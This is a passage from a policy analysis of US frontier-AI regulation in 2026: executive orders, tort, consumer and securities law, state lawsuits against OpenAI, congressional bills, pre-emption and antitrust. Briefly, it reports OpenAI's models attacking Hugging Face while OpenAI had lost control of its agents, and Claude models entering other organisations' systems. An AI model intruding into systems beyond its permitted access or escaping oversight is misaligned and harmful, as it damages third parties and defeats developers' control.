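This explains the federal steps well, but not the rest of the record. State data breach laws also cover companies that sell nothing to the government, and privacy rules later became law without any help from government purchasing, beginning with California's broad statute in 2018. Companies also have different interests in the two subjects, because better security usually protects their own business, while limits on collecting personal data threaten the income of those that depend on advertising. Those companies might have fought the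 2015 bill just as hard even if the government had been a large customer. Purchasing power can let a president act without Congress, but it doesn't explain why Congress refused the privacy bill.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

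Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", organisations selected for early access. The draft that the administration shelved in May had allowed 90 days, according to LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that the longer window was one of Trump's reasons for withdrawing the draft.

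The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds a model dangerous. A developer could submit a model, learn that it was very good at hacking into power stations, and still release it on schedule without violating the order.

Liu thinks the government could repeat what it did with cybersecurity, because it buys a lot of AI and other customers treat a federal contract as a recommendation. For example, agencies could refuse to buy a model whose developer had skipped the review. That would probably comply with the ban on licensing, since the developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

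How well this would work depends on how much the contracts are worth. A developer that could earn $100 million by releasing a model a month early would skip the review if it stood to lose $30 million in federal business, but not if it stood to lose $300 million. Losing direct revenue may not be much of a threat. In August 2025 OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, which suggests it wanted the government's business for other reasons. Liu's point about reputation is therefore stronger than the point about money.

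Inspectors general had been auditing agencies' security for years before the 2017 order, which made it easy to carry out. The AI order sets up a short examination of one model but no regular audit of the company that built it. A later president can also cancel an executive order by signing a new one.

Liu reports that soon after Trump signed the order, people working on AI policy called on Congress to make the review mandatory. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden wrote that the order "could provide a foundation" for more substantial federal oversight, and suggested that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. If most of them did, a mandatory review would add little to their burden. But Congress would still have to decide who could delay a release, and on what evidence.

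### Negligence

Someone harmed by an AI model can sue its developer under ordinary negligence law. The claimant generally has to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused an injury the law compensates.

Voluntary commitments mostly affect what counts as reasonable care. Wildeford explains that courts often look at what similar companies do. Once experts support a safety practice and it becomes common in an industry, a claimant can use it as evidence against a company that skipped it, even if some competitors skipped it too. If most frontier developers tested their models for help with biological weapons and one did not, the victims of an attack planned with that company's model could cite the other developers' tests as evidence against it.

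A company can be liable for carelessness even if the rest of its industry is equally careless. In 1928 two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. An AI developer that lowered its safeguards to match a rival's could be held liable on the same reasoning.

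A vague promise gives a jury little to compare with what the company did. For example, a pledge to "prioritise" safety research doesn't show how much research a careful company would do. A pledge to give outside testers two weeks with every new model is more useful because it shows how long the company thought testing should take. But American courts generally treat a company's own policy as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard. If the policy were the standard, a company with strict internal rules could be easier to sue than one with none.

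Causation may be harder to prove than carelessness. The claimant would have to show that the missing test would probably have revealed the danger and that the company would then have prevented the harm. Negligence law compensates people only after an injury, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

### Deceptive safety claims

Consumer protection law lets a state act before anyone can prove that a model caused a particular injury. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, uses a typical test. According to the *Complaint* (2026) from the Florida Attorney General's Office, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. To collect a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, the state must also show that the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The maximum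 total depends on how the court counts violations, and 100,000 of them would allow a penalty of up to $1 billion.

Laws like this have made voluntary promises binding before. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about how private their information was. Facebook settled by accepting an order about its privacy practices, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The FTC could enforce what a company had told its users even though the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights had failed in Congress.

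On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The lawsuits share lawyers and much of their text, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Much of the evidence concerns ChatGPT encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, or giving dangerous medical advice, but the states also cite the July attack on Hugging Face.

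Arizona's list of claims shows how varied the legal theories are. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, summarises them as:

1. false statements about safety, human oversight and suitability for teenagers;
2. hiding design features that make users dependent on the chatbot;
3. selling an addictive and dangerous product without adequate testing or age checks;
4. giving unlicensed and often inaccurate medical, legal and accounting advice;
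5. failing to secure test environments, and hiding the resulting hacks from consumers.

The eight states also cite a broken safety pledge. In 2023, OpenAI promised to give 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control AI smarter than humans. Florida, which misdates the pledge to 2022 in its complaint, alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on the oldest computers with the worst chips. Florida also alleges that OpenAI tested its GPT-4o model for one week instead of the months it needed, although the company's Preparedness Framework called for extensive evaluation of high-risk systems.

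Florida uses these episodes as background. Its deception count lists broader claims as false, such as that ChatGPT is safe and goes through adequate safety testing. A pledge about computing power would be hard to use alone, because breaking a promise doesn't prove that the company was lying when it made it, and few people choose a chatbot based on a research team's budget. But the pledge may help show that OpenAI knew about dangers it didn't explain to customers.

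The broader claims may fail because courts often dismiss general praise for a product as "puffery", meaning talk that no reasonable customer would rely on, and OpenAI can argue that "adequate" testing is a matter of opinion. California's lawsuit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*), includes a claim that is easier to check. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. But OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack. If OpenAI did promise constant oversight, that account is evidence against the company. SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements applies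 to similar conduct.

OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said a review of its misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

Besides money, the states are seeking orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI has specific safeguards, Zweifel-Keegan reports. Some also want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would resemble the Seoul promise to stop development, except that a judge could punish OpenAI for ignoring it. A judge may hesitate to issue one under a consumer law, particularly when there is no agreed test for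 alignment.

A settlement may be more likely. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger child protections to Facebook and Instagram, ending a trial and settling claims by nearly every state. Those protections bind only Meta, and Fortune notes that the company quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

Other authorities are still gathering evidence. Alabama has subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether the July incident broke the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Zweifel-Keegan cites a report that the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, covering security incidents, safeguards and marketing. Investigators could use the responses to compare what the companies told the public with what their staff knew.

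### Statements to investors

Securities law, which covers the sale of shares and similar investments, gives investors a claim when a company misleads them. Under the main American anti-fraud rule, an investor who sues must prove that:

- the company made a false or misleading statement about something important to a reasonable investor;
- it knew the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it;
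- the investor relied on the statement when buying or selling shares;
- the investor lost money as a result.

The rule also covers sales of shares in private companies, but it is easier to use against listed companies. If the shares trade in an efficient market, courts presume that investors relied on the price, and that the price reflected what the company had said in public. An investor therefore doesn't need to have read the company's safety framework. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are all listed and have published safety frameworks.

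A safety claim can lead to a securities case, as it did for the Brazilian mining company Vale. One of its dams collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. The American securities regulator alleged that Vale had obtained some stability certificates dishonestly while telling investors that all its dams were certified as stable. Vale paid $55.9 million in 2023 to settle the case. The regulator could check the claim about certification against Vale's records, which it could not have done with a statement that Vale cared deeply about safety.

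A safety pledge is often a statement about the future, which is harder to challenge. American law protects many forecasts and plans that listed companies publish with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. A company that says it intends to pause dangerous development, and warns that competition may change its plans, has told investors very little that could later prove false.

That protection does not apply when a company first sells shares to the public. If the registration document contains an important false statement, buyers can generally recover their losses from the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. In June 2026 OpenAI was preparing to file for a listing that analysts thought might value it at up to $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. A company in that position has a strong reason to check that it follows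 any safety practice it describes or, as under SB 53, to describe its practices loosely.

Securities law also protects investors, not the people a model might harm. If a company secretly skipped a safety test and released its model early, and its share price rose and stayed high, its shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

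## What moves legislatures to act and what stops them

Courts can hold a company to what it has said about safety, but in the United States only a legislature can require every developer to submit its models for testing or give an agency general power to stop a release. Congress debated both ideas in 2026. By early December it had adopted neither, although some AI companies were asking for regulation and members of both parties had written bills.

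### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Governments often replace a voluntary code with a law after something goes badly wrong, as the EU did with credit ratings after the 2008 financial crisis. AI caused no comparable disaster in 2026, but several events worried officials.

| Event | What changed | Sanction by early December |
|---|---|---|
| February: OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, allegedly in breach of SB 53 | Little | None known |
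| April: Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws | The White House considered reviewing models before release, then made the review voluntary | No penalty, but export controls in June |
| July: OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face | Senators and campaigners pressed for binding rules | Lawsuits by California and eight other states, partly over the attack and still undecided |
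| By September: Anthropic reported four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems | The White House Accord called for controls against this | None known |

Mythos had the clearest effect on the White House. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an administration that had consistently favoured deregulation. After Mythos, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett spoke of an order under which companies would release such models only "after they've been proven safe". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute took the change as recognition that "Big Tech cannot self-regulate" (quoted in Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*).

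The order President Trump signed on 2 June kept the review voluntary. Ten days later, the government went much further without a new law, using export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not an American citizen.

The attack on Hugging Face had more effect in Congress. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed mandatory government tests of the most advanced models but only a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026). By September he wanted reporting to be mandatory too. Organisations as different as Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies cited the summer's incidents and asked for binding standards written by the government in a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls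 on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted to delay a recess until Congress had passed safeguards.

Republican leaders were unmoved by the alarm over AI. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes House Speaker Mike Johnson saying that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had tremendous power over the companies. The June export controls give some support to his claim about government power.

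Nobody was hurt in the attack, so no victims or bereaved families lobbied for a law, and opponents could point out that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own. Even Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's September bill, thought the Senate should return before the election only if AI caused a "catastrophic event".

### Why some companies want a law

ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that executives were also asking for rules in September. One reason is that a law binds rivals. In the two-developer game, a law that made both developers careful would leave each better off. A company can therefore sincerely support a rule it would not follow alone. It may also want to help write the rule so that the law requires what the company already does.

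Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared what five large developers have asked for.

| Company | Who would check models | Could the government block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency, with independent assessors | Yes, if the risk of catastrophe is significant |
| OpenAI | CAISI, the existing federal testing centre, with independent audits | Not addressed |
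| Google | An industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers certify themselves | No discretionary power to block |
| Microsoft, in 2023 | A new regulator that licenses models and large data centres | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Meta | The government, working with company staff during training | No |

OpenAI also thinks every state law should require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reports. SB 53 doesn't require audits, so OpenAI is in effect asking California to strengthen a law that critics accuse it of breaking. The request also fits OpenAI's commercial interests, because it has promised under the White House Accord to hire an external auditor, and a law would impose the same cost on competitors that haven't made that promise.

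### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main terms. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check developers' models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

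To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft bill is weaker than what Anthropic has publicly asked for. Anthropic's policy framework calls for an agency with explicit power to block a release, and for measures such as assigning assessors at random. Hashim (2026) notes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators under the draft could certify themselves, and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by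 offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

A rival Senate draft reverses the order in Anthropic's draft. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the government could block certain unsafe models, and the company could then challenge the decision in court. If a court took three weeks to decide, a dangerous model might stay in use during that time under Anthropic's draft, while under the Senate draft a safe model might be off the market because an official made a mistake or had a grudge against the company.

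Anthropic has some reason to fear the second outcome, because a government directive in June cut off foreign access to two of its models. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and that Congress should guard against its abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that officials can never use the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that officials should be able to take a model down first and argue later, because some AI disasters might be irreversible. A short emergency block that expired unless a judge renewed it would address much of both concerns.

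Cimino added that the draft left out some of what Anthropic wants, and that some members of Congress won't support a bill without some limit on regulation. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and Anthropic is rewriting it. Hashim also praises the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research.

### The capture argument

Critics of company-backed bills often suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry influences its regulation so much that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. There are two opposing versions of this complaint about AI.

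Large companies may want heavy rules because smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a smaller developer, among those that have pushed back against the leading companies' proposals. A $5 million yearly audit, for example, would cost 0.025% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year and 5% for one that brings in $100 million. The state laws largely avoid this problem because their heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, for which the same audit would cost less than 1%. A duty to be able to shut a model down is harder to make fair, because a company that releases its model weights cannot switch off other people's copies.

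In the other version, large companies want light rules that prevent stricter ones. Hashim makes this charge against Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws and let only Congress tighten the federal rules. This seems the greater danger now, although the companies disagree too much to push a single bill through Congress. Meta, for example, rejects the pre-release review that Anthropic's framework calls for.

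### Whether only modest bills pass

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic, using evidence up to June 2026. It found that the strictest state bills had failed, while more modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law.

The main failure was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the next month after strong opposition from industry. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and would have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

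A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It also applies only to models trained with a very large amount of computation, so his objection to that limit was probably not decisive. The biggest change was that SB 53 drops the shutdown requirement and mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans.

The other state bills partly support CSIS's finding. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and then removed it. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. But Illinois required yearly independent audits, and the EU passed an act covering more models and kinds of harm than any American state law.

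This pattern rests on only three state laws and one prominent veto, so it could easily change. What counts as modest also depends on what companies already do. Six of them promised in September to hire external auditors, so a bill requiring audits is closer to industry practice now than it was in 2024. Voluntary commitments can help strong provisions pass by making them ordinary. Legislators are also still proposing shutdown requirements, including a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models.

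### One senator's objection

On 29 September 2026, the day of the White House Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. A single senator's objection blocks such a request (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

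Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Frontier developers would have had to adopt safety plans and give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have had to report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours for imminent threats to national security. Warner told the Senate he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible.

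According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power, and because he wanted a role for "independent judges" and a federal law to deal with the states' differing rules. He also warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

The objection about haste has some merit. The bill did not yet have a number, and unanimous consent would have skipped the committee hearings and amendments that can reveal mistakes. Cruz blocked this shortcut but did not defeat the bill in a vote. The ordinary route was blocked too, however. Everett and Gold (2026) reported that morning in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz's own talks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were at a standstill.

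Congress also had too many competing plans for any one of them to gather enough support.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would run it |
|---|---|---|
| Warner's September bill | Early access to models, safety plans, incident reports | A new board in the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Public safety frameworks and licensed outside evaluators | Commerce Department |
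| Draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Designing models to prevent catastrophe, with a power to block unsafe ones | Still in dispute |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Testing of advanced AI | Energy Department |
| Lieu and Moran's bill | A "kill switch" in powerful models | Department of Homeland Security |

### Federal pre-emption

Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same matter. A federal law can set a minimum standard (a floor) that states may exceed, or a maximum (a ceiling) that they may not, and most of the argument in Congress is about ceilings.

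In its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published in March, the Trump administration asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to create no new federal body to regulate AI (White House, 2026). Under this proposal, states could still enforce general laws on matters such as fraud and child protection, but they could not regulate how companies develop AI. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025 but dropped it.

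The case for one national rule is reasonable because a developer trains one model for the whole country, so the strictest state can end up setting terms for the other 49. So far this problem has been small, because California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions. CSIS argues that Congress should learn from the states' experiments instead of treating them as an obstacle.

Pre-emption of state laws can also help a federal bill pass, because it gives companies something they want in return for binding duties, but it loses the support of people who want strong rules. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak. The FRONTIER Act compromises by overriding state laws on AI development for only three years, but even this has lost it support among safety advocates and some Democrats. A time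 limit at least forces Congress to return to the subject and gives companies a reason to show that the federal rules work.

### China and the case for waiting

Johnson and Cruz both warn that regulation could make the United States lose its lead over China. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has written that delaying a release "even by a month" could be enough to lose it, and if he is right, Warner's 45 days would be too long.

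The bill required access for 45 days, however, and a company could use that time to run its own tests and keep developing its next model. Anthropic has since delayed training a new model by about that long, though no law required it. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argued that the country can improve safety without losing the race. His bill's security controls might even help in that race, since they would make models harder for foreign spies to steal. The China argument is stronger against an open-ended halt, which rivals abroad would have no duty to match.

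A better argument for waiting is that legislators will soon know more. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. The legal thresholds are based on how much computation leading models were expected to need, and developers have already found ways to use less. A federal law written now could lock in such mistakes for the whole country.

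People who agree about a law's flaws can still disagree about whether to pass it, because they disagree about the risk of a disaster. Suppose a law passed today would contain mistakes that do 10 units of harm, which another year of study would avoid, and that a disaster would do 2,000 units. If the law would cut the chance of a disaster during that year from 2% to 1%, waiting adds 20 units of expected harm, so acting now is better. If the law would cut the chance only from 0.4% to 0.2%, waiting adds 4 units, so waiting is better.

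Two things weaken the case for waiting. Laws take time to work. Illinois's audits, for example, will start about eighteen months after the governor signed the law requiring them. Legislators can also make mistakes easier to correct by letting an agency update the details or by having the law expire unless they renew it.

### The antitrust suit

Companies that want to slow down together before a law exists also risk being sued. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

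The claim has some basis, because the Sherman Act forbids deals like one between rival carmakers to delay better cars, which would hurt their customers. But the subscribers have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar conduct by competitors is not enough. Companies may also generally lobby together for a law. The suit is therefore weak if it rests only on public essays and speeches, but it would be much stronger if executives had privately agreed on a date or a limit.

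Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could shelter ordinary price-fixing or let large companies agree on rules that hurt small ones.

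The suit could make legislation more or less likely. It may make executives more cautious about publicly supporting a slowdown. It also gives them a reason to prefer a law, because companies can each obey a statutory limit without making an agreement with one another.

### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins on 3 November 2026 and take control in January. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. But campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly and groups that favour safety rules did well, so legislators who feared the industry's money now have less reason to fear it.

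Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass by early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, probably to Cantwell. She has already published a plan for catastrophic risks, and a House Democrat has drafted a bill to help people harmed by AI sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

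A bill will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats will need Republican support. Some is available from Senator Josh Hawley, who wants mandatory tests before AI models are released. Trump would also find it awkward to veto a bill that required the audits in the White House Accord, since he signed the Accord.

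Other governments may act before the United States does. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments could agree on a declaration in that time, but a binding treaty would be unusually fast. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after the Vienna Convention, and the Rotterdam Convention came into force more than five years after governments adopted it. Guterres has no power to impose a framework, and his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to press governments to meet the deadline.
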